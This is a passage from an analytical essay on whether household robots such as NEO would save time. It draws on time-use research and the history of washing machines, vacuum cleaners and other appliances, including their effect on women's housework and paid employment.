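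People with high incomes could pay a person instead. At the newsletter's rate of $40 an hour for household help, the NEO subscription would buy about 12 hours of a person's work each month, and the work would probably be better than NEO's. The couple with a cleaner for three hours every Friday would pay her about $520 a month at that rate. If NEO could replace her, the money saved would cover its subscription, but the couple would gain no free time.

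*Bringing Robots Home* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that relief from chores could be worth around $500 billion across the United States. The paper shows no calculation, but two hours a week for every American aged 15 or over, valued at $19 an hour, comes to about $540 billion a year. Robots would have to remove all of that work to produce such a gain, and most of the gain would be free time, which GDP doesn't count.

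### Women and parents

Women would save more time than men because they do more housework. If the experts' ten-year figures for cleaning, laundry, cooking, kitchen clean-up and gardening are applied to the American diaries, the average woman would save about 48 minutes a day and the average man about 27.

Hertog and colleagues' higher scores produce much larger savings, shown below for people aged 20 to 59. The savings exclude people who did no unpaid work, so the figure for Japanese men can exceed their average. The last two columns give the share of each group that might be free to take a job.

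| Group | Unpaid work on a weekday | Possible saving | Free for a full-time job | Free for a part-time job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese women | 4 h 52 min | 3.5 hours | 2% | 5–7% |
| British women | 4 h 50 min | 3 hours | 0.5% | 4% |
| British men | 2 h 21 min | 1.5 hours | 1% | 2% |
| Japanese men | 53 min | Just under 1 hour | 0.3% | 1% |

Robots would narrow the gap in hours between men and women without making the division of work any fairer. If everyone's unpaid work halved, British women would do about 75 minutes a day more than men, down from 149, but they would still do two-thirds of the total.

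At the top of the projected range, automation could free 9.3 percent of Japanese women and 5.8 percent of British women to take up paid work. Hertog and colleagues counted anyone neither working nor studying who would gain more than four hours of free time between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., which they considered enough for a part-time job, or more than eight, enough for a full-time one. They treat the result as an upper limit, since people also stay out of work for other reasons, such as poor health or a lack of suitable jobs.

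Women of an age to have young children could save the most time, but they are among the least likely to be able to use it to take a job. A robot that does the dishes and laundry might save a mother two hours, but in twenty-minute pieces between feeds and naps, and someone still has to be with the baby. She might instead get an earlier night or a less hectic evening. Experts think childcare is the hardest household work to automate, and many doubted that parents would accept a machine for it even if one existed.

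### Older and disabled people

Time-use forecasts are a poor guide to what robots could do for people who can't do chores themselves. A woman who can no longer carry a laundry basket records no time on laundry, so a robot that did her washing would count as saving her no time. Hertog and colleagues' sample also includes no one over 59.

A NEO subscription looks like poor value for an older person living alone if it only saves her own time. To break even, the robot would have to take over nearly all of the roughly 28 hours a month that the average American woman spends on cleaning, laundry and kitchen clean-up. If she would otherwise need paid help at $40 an hour, it would have to replace only about three hours of that help a week. But a helper also talks to her and may notice that she has stopped eating, so three hours of a robot's cleaning would be worth less to her than three hours of a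 helper's time.

Some disabled people might value a robot because it would spare them from waiting for help. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair drops his phone at noon and can't pick it up, and his carer comes at six. Picking it up would take a carer a few seconds, too short for a time-use survey to record, but without help he spends the afternoon unable to call anyone. A robot that only fetched things and opened doors would be a small convenience for most buyers, but it could make this man much more independent.

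He might not need the robot to be autonomous either. If he could steer it himself, by voice or with a controller he can use, even a slow robot would let him decide when to have a drink or open the curtains. A remote operator could do the same jobs, but he would depend on a stranger who sees into his home. Reliability would matter more to him than to other owners, because he can't pick up what the robot drops. A robot that fails one time in ten could still be very useful if he also has a carer, but replacing the carer with it could be dangerous.

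Ageing populations will probably increase demand for such help. Fukuda and colleagues estimate that by 2060 Japan would need 11 percent more unpaid family care than its people would supply at today's rates, and the UK 6 percent more. The automation in their adjusted forecast would cover both gaps but still leave Japan well short of childcare. The forecast also relies on experts' guesses about care for adults, which is far harder to automate safely than folding towels. Fukuda and colleagues also warn that time-use surveys may undercount family care, which would make the gaps larger.

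Governments have some reason to pay for these machines. Hertog and colleagues point to a European Commission report in favour of digital tools in care services and to similar hopes in Japan. If a public programme paid for a robot and cut a disabled person's hours of human care to match, that person could end up worse off. A person with dementia may also be unable to consent to a machine that films the home.

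### Who would have to go without

At $499 a month, NEO costs almost $6,000 a year. That is about 7.5 percent of $80,000, the median American household income according to the newsletter, and 20 percent of a $30,000 income. The minimum six months would cost about $3,000. The experts in Lehdonvirta and colleagues' survey had expected much cheaper machines. Omori and colleagues report that these experts forecast a cost of 15,000 to 150,000 yen a year for automated cooking, or very roughly $100 to $1,000.

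The table of break-even hours shows that a low-wage household has to save twice as many hours as a typical one to justify the same robot. This is partly a result of measuring time in money. A cleaner's evening may matter as much to her as an engineer's does to the engineer, but she can't pay as much for it. A single parent with two jobs may need the time most but be least able to afford the robot. Nor could a cleaner who saved 50 hours a month necessarily earn more, since her employers might have no more work to offer.

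Hertog and colleagues warn that household technology could widen the gap in free time between rich and poor. They cite Japanese women in part-time and fixed-term jobs, who at ages 40 to 44 earn around 30 percent less a year than regular employees. For them, doing the chores themselves may make more sense than buying a machine and looking for more paid work. With childcare, the researchers add, the divide could run the other way, because educated parents may be warier of machines that read to children or teach them. Richer children could then get more human attention, while poorer children get more of it from devices.

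Renting a robot by the hour avoids the large bill, but it isn't cheap for the time it saves. Tau's service costs $30 an hour, so for someone who values their time at $10 an hour, each rented hour would have to save three hours of cleaning. If neighbours in five flats split NEO's subscription instead, each flat would pay about $100 a month and would need to save ten hours a month to break even at the same $10 rate. They would also have to agree on a schedule and on who deals with the robot's mistakes.

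Prices may fall, as they did for washing machines and refrigerators, which began as luxuries. But a low price doesn't guarantee that nearly everyone will buy. Robot vacuums cost far less than humanoids, and after about 20 years on the market only 13 percent of American homes have one, according to the newsletter. Some of the other households can't afford one, and some would rather do the vacuuming themselves or pay a cleaner who also does the bathroom.

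## Whether earlier household machines reduced housework

A forecast that machines will save 43 percent of the time people spend on laundry assumes that people will keep washing the same amount. If they wash more once it takes less effort, they will save less time, and possibly none. The twentieth century is the best guide to whether this happens, because machines changed housework more in that period than robots have so far. The economist Emanuela Cardia, whose research is the subject of *'Fridges and washing machines liberated women'* (2009), notes that the share of American households with running water rose from 25 percent in 1890 to 83 percent in 1950, while the share with electricity rose from 8 to 94 percent.

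### The same hours with better machines

The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Scientific American* in 1974 that full-time housewives in the US spent about as many hours on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s, although vacuum cleaners, refrigerators and washing machines had become common in between. She compared surveys from the 1960s with published tables from week-long time diaries that the US Department of Agriculture had collected from homemakers between 1924 and 1932. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, puts the figure at around 52 hours a week early in the century and 56 in the late 1960s.

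Vanek's result applies only to women without paid jobs. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, notes that Vanek found employed women did less housework than their predecessors. But the result for housewives is harder to explain, because they had the machines and no paid job limiting their time for housework.

### Where the saved time went

Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, gave the best-known explanation in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*. She summarises it in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in Invention & Technology, with laundry as one of her main examples. The average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964. By the 1980s, according to Cowan, the average American housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

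If the weight of a household's weekly laundry rose tenfold and the hours spent on it hardly changed, the time per pound fell by about 90 percent. A household that kept washing the old amount would have saved more than five hours a week. This estimate is rough because Cowan's figures for weight and hours come from different years.

Households began doing more laundry. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Housewives began changing both sheets every week, instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and putting a clean one on top. Teenagers changed their underwear every day instead of every weekend. When no-iron fabrics arrived in the early 1960s, families used their own machines to wash clothes they had once sent to the dry cleaner or the corner laundry.

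Housewives also took over work that other people had done for pay. In the early twentieth century, many families hired a laundress, including some very poor ones where the wife was disabled or worked full-time. Others used commercial steam laundries, which by the 1920s operated in nearly every urban neighbourhood. Buying a washing machine seemed more sensible than paying for a service every week, partly because nobody paid the housewife for her time. A woman who had sent her washing out could therefore do more laundry after buying a machine than before.

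Vacuum cleaners had similar effects. Families who had beaten their rugs outside twice a year began vacuuming them every week, and many moved into larger homes with more carpet. Better-off households were losing their servants at about the same time, so the wife took over the cleaning. General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid because it would not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages, but someone in the family still had to push it.

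Cars made driving on household errands a chore, which it had hardly been before. Grocers, bakers and doctors had once come to the house, but as more housewives learned to drive, many businesses stopped delivering. Cowan quotes an expert who estimated in 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. That increase of roughly six hours is enough to offset a large saving in cooking or cleaning time.

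Cowan distinguishes the effort of housework from the time it takes, and credits the machines with reducing the effort. Scrubbing sheets by hand was exhausting, and someone had to carry in and heat the water first. "Drudgery had disappeared, but the laundry hadn't," she writes in Invention & Technology. Time-use diaries don't measure this improvement, since an hour at the washboard and an hour of sorting and folding both count as an hour.

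Some technologies removed a task altogether. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a mother might nurse a child with measles for a month or one with pneumonia for six months. Cowan thinks nursing may have been the most time-consuming part of housework. If so, it is a little puzzling that total hours did not fall once most nursing was gone. Perhaps other work filled the time, or diaries kept in ordinary weeks missed the long illnesses.

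### Germs and rising standards

Cowan describes people wanting cleaner homes and clothes. Mokyr argues that they did so because scientists discovered how infections spread and women came to believe their families' health depended on housework.

In Mokyr's model, a household cares about goods, leisure and health. Health, H, depends on the surroundings, E, and on what the household does with the goods it buys, X, and the hours of housework it puts in, L:

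H = E + f₁(X₁, L₁) + f₂(X₂, L₂) + …

Each f is the true effect of one activity, such as boiling milk or scrubbing the kitchen floor. Nobody knows these effects exactly, so people act on beliefs. Mokyr writes the believed effect as (A − ε)F, where F is the best scientific account of the activity's effect, A measures how close scientific knowledge is to the truth, and ε measures how far a particular household's knowledge lags behind the science.

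A mother who thinks a dirty feeding bottle is harmless will clean it only if the dirt bothers her. If a doctor persuades her that the bottle could kill her baby, she starts boiling it after every feed. A better stove shortens each boiling, but she still spends more time on bottles than she did before the doctor's advice. She may also overestimate the health benefits of cleaning, in which case she cleans more than her family's health requires and gives up leisure without any health benefit.

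The Wilson Quarterly's *The Housework Monster* summarises Mokyr's history of beliefs about hygiene and disease. A movement for better hygiene began after 1815 and grew quickly between 1830 and 1870, before anyone clearly understood why dirt was dangerous. In the 1850s, investigators showed that contaminated water spread cholera and typhoid. The germ theory of disease gained acceptance after 1865, and in the 1880s and 1890s researchers identified a new disease-causing organism about every two years.

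The extra cleaning probably saved some lives. In *Germ Theory at Home*, Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Li measured child mortality by linking American households from one census to the next and checking whether their young children were still there. After germ theory spread, mortality fell most clearly among the children of doctors and of high-status parents, who presumably learned of it early and could afford to act on it. The study can't separate the effect of cleaning from that of safer milk or better medical care, which the same parents may also have bought. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss higher standards of cleanliness as fussiness or the work of advertisers.

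Germ theory explains longer hours of housework in the late nineteenth century better than in the 1960s. By then antibiotics had made many infections much less dangerous, so the health reason for scrubbing should have weakened. Mokyr's model also allows that people may clean because they enjoy a clean home or because it brings them social status. He accepts some of Cowan's explanation too, including the loss of servants and the extra carpets that came with higher incomes.

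Mokyr rejects the idea, which he attributes to the economist Juliet Schor, that housework hours stayed long because the market put no price on a housewife's time. Even a woman with no prospect of a job gives up leisure when she cleans, so she has a reason to stop once more cleaning no longer seems worth it. This is a fair point about women who could set their own hours, but it is less convincing for wives whose husbands or mothers-in-law decided how clean the house had to be.

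If families chose the higher standards, they gained from the machines even when they saved no time. Mokyr reports Cowan's observation that an American housewife in 1950 could produce alone a middle-class standard of cleanliness, health and comfort that had required three or four servants a century earlier. Far more families could therefore have that standard.

### Housewives, all women or everyone

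Later research has cast doubt on the claim that housework stayed constant. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the diaries behind Vanek's comparison, many of which had turned up in the US National Archives, and analysed the original entries alongside more recent diaries. Over the 85 years covered, the time rural American women spent on core housework, meaning cooking and cleaning, kept falling, though increases in childcare and shopping offset part of the decline.

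The average time spent on housework can fall even if people in the same circumstances do as much as before. Cowan puts housework at 50 to 60 hours a week for full-time housewives and 35 for employed wives. She reports that the share of married women in the labour force rose from 24.8 percent in 1950 to 50.1 percent in 1980. If housewives did 55 hours a week in both years and employed wives did 35, the average for married women would have fallen from 50 hours to 45 solely because more wives took jobs.

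Gershuny and Harms used a statistical method called Oaxaca decomposition to separate this kind of change from others. It splits the change in an average as follows:

total change = change due to different circumstances + change in behaviour within the same circumstances.

Gershuny and Harms found over 93 percent of the original diarists in the 1920 or 1930 census, which let them fill in many details about circumstances such as family size and paid work. Most of the historical shift turned out to be a change in behaviour rather than in these circumstances. The researchers attribute part of that change to labour-saving technology, which is plausible, but their method cannot measure how much, because the behavioural share also includes the effects of ready-made food, more help from husbands and a greater tolerance of dust.

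Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated time spent on housework across the whole century by linking old diary studies of particular groups, such as farm wives, to modern surveys of the general population. Her estimates show why people looking at the same history can disagree about whether housework fell.

| Who is counted | Period | Change in weekly hours |
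|---|---|---|
| Full-time housewives (figures from Mokyr) | Early century to late 1960s | Up about 4 |
| Women of prime working age (Ramey) | 1900 to 1965 | Down about 6 |
| Women of prime working age (Ramey) | 1965 to 2005 | Down about 12 |
| Men of prime working age (Ramey) | 1900 to 2005 | Up about 13 |
| Average per person (Ramey) | 1900 to 2005 | Up slightly |

Over the century, women of working age cut their housework by about 18 hours a week, while men increased theirs by about 13. With equal numbers of each, the average for the two sexes would have fallen by about two and a half hours. The average for the whole population still rose slightly, probably because its makeup changed. By 2005 there were fewer children, who do little housework, relative to adults. More people also lived alone, and cooking for one takes more than a quarter of the time it takes to cook for four.

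Other estimates for the period after 1965 are similar. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), found that American women's unpaid work at home fell by more than ten hours a week between 1965 and 2003, while men's rose by about four. Mokyr cites a study by Bryant that found a 14 percent decline in housework between the 1920s and the 1960s, about a third of it due to changes in who was in the sample. For a 52-hour week, that would be a decline of about seven hours, close to Ramey's six.

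Other estimates of the decline are much larger. Cardia says that a woman spent 58 hours a week on household chores in 1900 and 18 in 1975, and Mokyr reports an estimate by the economist Stanley Lebergott of 70 hours in 1900 and 30 in 1970. Both imply a 40-hour fall, more than twice what Ramey found over a longer period. Part of the gap may come from a narrower definition of chores, since time spent on childcare and shopping was growing while time spent on cooking and cleaning shrank. Ramey's estimates deserve more trust because she took care to make her figures comparable.

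The timing of the decline is hard to explain by machines alone. On Ramey's figures, women's hours of housework fell about three times as fast each year after 1965 as before, although running water, electricity and the washing machine had reached most American homes by then. Families may have raised their standards while the machines were new and only later taken the time saved as free time. Or the later decline may owe more to women's jobs, smaller families and men's contribution to housework than to machines.

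Men's contribution grew. The Society Pages' *Interpreting changing household patterns* (2015) reports that American women did 6.8 times as much housework as men in 1965 and 1.7 times as much in 2012. The change was greater among married parents. Mothers did 22 times as much cooking, cleaning and laundry as fathers in 1965, and the ratio has since fallen to 3.4. When a husband starts washing up, his wife's hours fall without any help from a machine, and the household's total may not change.

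Outside the United States, the decline seems to have levelled off. Hertog and colleagues note that nearly all British and Japanese homes had the main electric appliances by the late 1970s, and that time spent on domestic work has fallen only slightly since the 1980s. This fits the view that appliances reduce housework as they spread but bring no further reduction afterwards. Australian women's total household work rose slightly between 1992 and 2006, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, March 2009*.

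| Australian women, hours and minutes a week | 1992 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and clean-up | 8:17 | 8:03 | −0:14 |
| Laundry and clothes care | 3:58 | 3:23 | −0:35 |
| Other housework | 4:54 | 3:51 | −1:03 |
| Household management | 0:28 | 1:10 | +0:42 |
| Childcare | 5:43 | 6:53 | +1:10 |
| Shopping and services | 6:25 | 6:46 | +0:21 |
| All household work, including other tasks | 33:22 | 33:43 | +0:21 |

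These women spent almost 100 minutes a week less on laundry and other housework, but over two hours more on childcare, shopping and running the household. Whether that counts as a failure to save time depends on how they felt about the change. A mother who spends less time ironing and more time playing with her son may do the same amount of unpaid work, but she probably enjoys it more.

Total housework therefore fell for American women but not for the average American, at least over the century as a whole. The case for a decline also looks much stronger for cooking and cleaning than for all unpaid work. The cooking and cleaning figures are more relevant to robots, because a machine that folds towels is not expected to reduce the time parents spend with their children.

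### Comparing homes with and without appliances

All these historical comparisons share the weakness of using the passing of time as a stand-in for owning machines. A survey that records both housework and appliances should allow a more direct test. In *Appliances and their impact*, Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) used the 1997 Australian time-use survey, which listed each household's equipment. They found that appliances rarely reduced the time women spent on unpaid work and were sometimes associated with more of it. They also found that machines did little to change how men and women divided the work.

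It would be a mistake to conclude that buying a tumble dryer gives people more laundry to do. Households choose their appliances, and the ones with the most laundry have the most reason to buy a dryer. In an invented example, a family of five with a dryer spends eight hours a week on laundry and would spend ten without it. A couple without a dryer spends three. The comparison between the two homes breaks down like this:

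observed difference = effect of the dryer + difference that would exist anyway
(8 − 3) = (8 − 10) + (10 − 3)
5 = −2 + 7

The dryer saves the family two hours, but a researcher comparing the two homes would find its owners doing five hours more. Comparing only families of the same size removes most of this bias, but one family of five may still have more laundry than another because it plays football or rewears clothes less often, and surveys seldom ask about that. Comparisons can also make an appliance look more useful than it is. People who hate washing up, for example, may both buy a dishwasher and do as little in the kitchen as they can.

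In *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004), Jonathan Gershuny accused Bittman and colleagues of treating differences between people at one time as if they showed how people's behaviour changes when they acquire a machine. He wrote that they knew of this risk but made the mistake anyway. He also disputed that their data were so unusual, since many diary surveys after 1980 had asked about equipment. He thought researchers seldom used those answers because they are difficult to analyse and interpret.

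Gershuny is right about the method. The Australian result is weak evidence that appliances add to housework, and it can't rule out that they save a good deal of it. But it is evidence against very large savings. If dishwashers and dryers each saved hours of work a week, the data would probably show it unless owners were very different from their neighbours. A convincing test would follow the same homes before and after they got a machine, preferably with a lottery to decide who got it first.

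### What happened with robot vacuums

Researchers have come somewhat closer to that kind of test with robot vacuums, by giving people a machine and watching what happened. In a review of this work, Ray and colleagues report that robot vacuums reduced the time people spent cleaning. They also report that in homes where women had usually done the vacuuming, men and children took on some of the cleaning when the robot arrived.

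In a well-known 2007 field study, Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University compared families given a Roomba robot vacuum with families given a light conventional one. The Roomba had the larger effect on household habits. More family members took part in cleaning, and people ran the robot when it suited them instead of waiting for the usual cleaning day. The study covered only a handful of families, and interest in the robot may fade as the novelty wears off.

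A robot vacuum also creates some new chores. In *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 households and followed them for six months. They found that people adapted both their homes and their routines to the robot. Someone has to clear the floor, empty the machine and free it when it gets stuck.

These small jobs matter because owners tend to run a robot more often than they would push a vacuum. Suppose a man used to vacuum once a week for 40 minutes, and each run of his robot takes five minutes of his time. If he runs it twice a week, he saves half an hour. If he runs it every day, he saves only five minutes but has much cleaner floors. A time-use diary might record the daily runs as an end to vacuuming and an increase in tidying, so an estimate of time saved based only on vacuuming would be far too high.

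The shift in who does the work is encouraging but may be limited. Ray and colleagues note that men more often set up digital equipment at home, and that a fairer division of time could also reinforce the idea that technical jobs are for men. A husband who schedules the robot from his phone may feel that he now does the floors, even if his wife still clears them beforehand, which is most of the remaining work.

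### A machine that does the extra work too

Past machines left people with part of every job, so even with a washing machine, each extra load takes someone time. Mokyr remarked in 2000 that nobody had yet mechanised folding laundry and putting it back. With a general-purpose robot that could do these things, higher standards would no longer mean longer hours for people, because the robot would do the extra work too.

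How far it breaks the connection depends on how much the robot leaves undone. The time a person spends is

human time = amount of work × human time per item.

If a robot folds four shirts in five properly and the owner refolds the fifth, the owner's folding time drops by 80 percent. That saving would disappear if the household had five times as many shirts to fold, or twenty times as many if the robot failed with only one shirt in twenty. Laundry grew about tenfold in Cowan's account, which would more than cancel the saving in the first case but not in the second. Another tenfold increase is hard to imagine, though, since people already change their clothes every day.

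Standards could rise more in other parts of the house. A robot that tidies at night costs its owner almost nothing extra to run, so a family might come to expect a spotless kitchen every morning and ironed sheets every week. People who hire a robot by the hour, as Tau's customers do, have a reason to stop once the house is clean enough, because they pay for each extra hour.

A household with servants may be the closest precedent for a machine that does everything. Wealthy families had high standards without doing the scrubbing, but someone had to give instructions, check the work and deal with mistakes. Ten minutes of supervision a day is easy to accept if the robot does an hour of chores that people used to do, but less so if most of that hour is work nobody did before.

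A household could also lose time by replacing a person with a robot, as families did when they replaced a laundress with a washing machine. If a couple replaced their Friday cleaner with a robot, they would have to instruct it, rescue it and clean whatever it missed. They would do more housework themselves, even if the total human work in their home fell.

A robot may also create tasks that it can't do, much as the car did. Online shopping has already replaced some of the trips that Cowan described, but a robot that folds laundry can't take a child to hockey practice or sit with her at the doctor's. If parents spend the time they save on more of these tasks, they will still do many hours of unpaid work, even if the robot cleans well.

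Households without a robot could end up doing more housework. People clean partly because they care how others see them, and they learn what counts as clean from other people's homes. If half the parents at a school had machines that ironed every shirt, a mother without one might start ironing her son's shirts too.

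## What people do with time freed from chores

People may use some of the time a robot saves to keep their floors cleaner and iron more shirts. They can spend the rest on paid work or leisure. The argument that robots free people holds only if they spend that time on something they value more than the chores. A woman who replaces ten hours of mopping with ten hours at a supermarket till has more money but no more free time.

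### Why saved time can go either way

The usual starting point in economics is Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, which treats a household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' time. Everything the household enjoys then has a full price:

full price = cost of the goods + hours used × what an hour could earn.

Suppose a woman who earns $20 an hour has friends to dinner once a week. The groceries cost $40, cooking and clearing up take four hours, and the dinner itself takes three. If her time is valued at her wage, the full price of the dinner is $40 + 7 × $20, or $180. If a robot does three of the four hours of cooking and clearing up, the full price falls to $40 + 4 × $20, or $120.

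If a household robot cuts the time a woman spends hosting a dinner for friends from seven hours to four, and she still hosts one a week, she gains three hours a week. She is better off and wants more of other things too, so she may spend some of that time earning money for a holiday. Economists call this an income effect, and here it raises paid work. But dinners now also take less time relative to her other activities, so she may host two a week. They would take eight hours instead of seven, and the extra hour has to come out of her job or her other free time. This is a substitution effect, which Becker argues tends to lower hours of paid work. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

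Becker's model groups chores and leisure as time spent on consumption. In 1977, the economist Reuben Gronau separated them using a test similar to Margaret Reid's.

In Gronau's model, a person with a job does housework only as long as an hour of it is worth more than an hour's pay. A robot that takes over chores makes her better off without changing the pay she gives up for an hour off, so she takes more leisure. She also does more paid work if her hours of chores fall by more than her leisure grows. A person without a job may only gain leisure, unless the robot frees enough time to make a job worth taking.

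There is some reason to expect paid work to rise. Dinkelman (2010), in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, points out that people want only so many meals, which limits how much more they will cook when cooking gets easier. Demand for clean towels is probably limited in the same way, though demand for dinners with friends is less so.

### The case that appliances sent wives out to work

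About 5 percent of married American women had paid jobs in 1900 and about 50 percent in 1980. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much of that rise household appliances could explain.

Every household in the model consists of a man and a woman. The man always works 40 hours a week for pay. The woman does all the housework and either takes a 40-hour job or has no job. Housework takes 58 hours a week with the old equipment and 18 with modern appliances. Appliances get about 8 percent cheaper each year, and each household decides when to buy them. Women's pay rises from 48 to 59 percent of men's over the period, as it did in reality.

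The couple's well-being depends on bought goods, home-produced goods and their combined leisure:

U = 0.33 ln(bought goods) + 0.20 ln(home-produced goods) + 0.47 ln(leisure).

This example of the model leaves out savings and the cost of the appliances. The couple have 224 waking hours a week between them. With the old equipment, they have 126 hours of leisure if the woman stays at home and 86 if she takes a job. The lost leisure lowers their utility by 0.47 × ln(126/86), or 0.18. If she earns 48 percent of the man's pay, the extra income raises their utility by 0.33 × ln(1.48), or 0.13. The loss is larger than the gain, so she stays at home. The table gives the same calculations for other cases.

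| Equipment | Her pay compared with his | Loss from less leisure | Gain from her pay | Does she take a job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 48% | 0.18 | 0.13 | No |
| Old | 59% | 0.18 | 0.15 | No |
| Modern | 48% | 0.13 | 0.13 | Almost indifferent |
| Modern | 59% | 0.13 | 0.15 | Yes |

In the full model, women can also work for only part of their lives, so employment rates can fall between zero and 100 percent. Married women's employment rises by 51 percentage points in the long run. It rises by 28 points with better appliances but no change in relative pay, and by only 10 with better pay but no appliances. The remaining 13 points come from combining the two, because few women who already have 58 hours of housework take a job when pay rises.

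Greenwood and colleagues conclude that appliances explain more than half of the rise. In their model, leisure also grows by 14 percent, so the saved time goes partly to jobs and partly to rest, as one would expect from Gronau's account.

### Whether the model's assumptions hold

The result depends heavily on the assumption that modern appliances save 40 hours a week. Ramey's more careful estimates suggest that women's housework fell by about 18 hours a week over the century. If housework falls by 18 hours in the simplified model, the couple loses 0.15 in leisure when the woman takes a job. That loss equals the gain from her pay at the 1980 rate and exceeds the gain at the 1900 rate, so appliances alone would no longer bring her close to taking a job. The full model might respond differently, but its headline figure would very probably be lower.

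The model also assumes that appliances replace housework. Greenwood and colleagues built a second version in which women can divide their time freely, and household technology again accounts for about half of the rise. But in this version, cheaper equipment raises paid work only if it substitutes for a woman's time. If the equipment makes her time at home more productive instead, as a good oven might for a keen baker, she does more housework and less paid work. A robot that does the whole chore should be a closer substitute for human time than a washing machine.

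A model that reproduces the rise in women's employment doesn't prove that appliances caused it. Over the same century, office jobs replaced much heavy manual work and attitudes to working wives changed. Greenwood and colleagues accept that both may have mattered but leave them out to keep the model simple. They argue that without appliances, women could not have spent more time outside the home, whatever people thought of working wives. That seems too strong, since some households had other ways to cut housework, such as laundries, fewer children and husbands who cooked.

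### Later estimates

Economists who have compared places or households with different access to appliances mostly find smaller effects. In *Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"*, Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008) compared appliance prices between countries and found that women's employment rose where appliances became cheaper relative to other goods. But falling prices accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the increase in the UK between 1975 and 1999. Most British homes already had the main appliances by then, so the effect could have been larger earlier.

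The United States in the 1960s offers a better test. University of Notre Dame's *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership* reports that the share of married women with jobs rose from 33 to 43 percent over the decade, while the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11 to 28 percent. Employment among single women hardly changed. Simply comparing married women could mislead, because those with jobs can more easily afford a dryer. *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer, 2010) therefore predicts each wife's ownership from how common the appliance was among single women in her state. It attributes about 40 percent of the decade's rise in married women's employment to appliances. This is probably the best support for Greenwood and colleagues' view, though states where single women owned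 more appliances may also have offered wives better jobs.

*Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, 2025) covers a more recent period in Peru, when the price of imported refrigerators and washing machines fell by about 75 percent relative to average income. In a 2010 survey, the median woman in a home with both appliances spent 5.1 hours a day on chores and 5.0 on paid work, while the median woman without them spent 6.7 hours on chores and 4.2 on paid work. The difference in paid work was about half the difference in chores. Men's time was almost the same in both groups. Homes with appliances are also richer, so the appliances may not explain all of the difference between the women.

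Using a model, Medina and colleagues estimate that the price fall alone raised the share of women in the labour force by 4 percentage points. They describe this as a tenth of the total rise, but it is nearer a fifth of the 22 points they report for 1993 to 2017. The gap between men's and women's wages also widened by about 3 points, because more women were looking for work. Women who already had jobs could therefore lose a little when machines freed other women to compete with them.

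Electricity changed jobs as well as chores in the United States. Vidart, in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, finds that it created openings for skilled women, and that this explains a quarter of the rise in their employment between 1880 and 1940. Lewis (2013), in *The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change*, compares communities that got power at different times between 1930 and 1960, partly because of where companies built power plants. Lewis finds that electricity in the home had no immediate effect on women's employment, but teenage daughters stayed at school more, and girls who grew up in homes with modern equipment were more likely to have jobs as adults.

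Lewis's result could explain why women's employment rose so much after 1950, years after many homes got electricity. It also means that a study measuring employment soon after a machine arrives could miss most of the effect. Robots probably can't have the same effect in rich countries, where hardly any girls leave school to do housework.

| Place and period | What changed | Share of the rise in women's employment explained |
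|---|---|---|
| United States, 1900–1980 (Greenwood and colleagues) | Appliances | More than half |
| United States, 1880–1940 (Vidart) | New jobs for skilled women due to electricity | About 25% |
| United States, 1960s (Coen-Pirani and colleagues) | Appliances | About 40% |
| United Kingdom, 1975–1999 (Cavalcanti and Tavares) | Cheaper appliances | 10–15% |
| Peru, 1993–2017 (Medina and colleagues) | Cheaper imported appliances | About 10–20% |

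The figures cover different machines and periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. They suggest that household machines helped women into paid work but were usually not the main cause.

### Whether the job or the washing machine came first

Part of the link between appliances and women's employment exists because women with jobs bought appliances. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* summarises research by Bose, Jain and Walker on American counties where wartime factories drew women into work in the 1940s. Those counties later had more working women, and a county where the share was 6 percentage points higher had refrigerator and washing machine ownership about 7 points higher. The researchers call appliances the "fruits" of liberation rather than its cause. Ruth Schwartz Cowan similarly thought that housewives first found they needed a job, then found that a washing machine let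 them take one without lowering their family's standard of living.

Bose, Jain and Walker add that the average time working-age women spent on housework fell by less than four hours a week between 1920 and 1970, too little to explain a large rise in women's paid work. This is a serious objection to the 40-hour fall in Greenwood and colleagues' model, but it is less damaging to the general idea that having less housework helped women take jobs, because an average can hide a large fall among the women who did.

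British evidence also suggests that wives' jobs were a reason for buying machines. *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy* (Scott and Pavlisa, 2025) reports that, in a 1953 survey, households in which the wife had a job were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to own a washing machine or a refrigerator, after allowing for income. The difference is sizeable because fewer than 10 percent of the sample owned either. An extra pound of the wife's earnings was also about twice as strongly linked to ownership as an extra pound of her husband's.

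A woman may buy a washing machine because she has a job, and may then be able to keep the job because she has the machine. Similarly, the first people to buy household robots may already work long hours, so a survey that found robot owners doing more paid work would not show that the robots were the cause.

### Electricity in South Africa and India

The best-known study of this kind in a poorer country looks at rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, where almost 80 percent of households cooked with wood in the mid-1990s. After apartheid, the national power company connected communities quickly, but not at random. Dinkelman therefore used the slope of the land to predict which communities got electricity between 1996 and 2001, because power lines are more expensive to build on steeper ground. This gives a fair comparison if slope affects jobs only through electricity.

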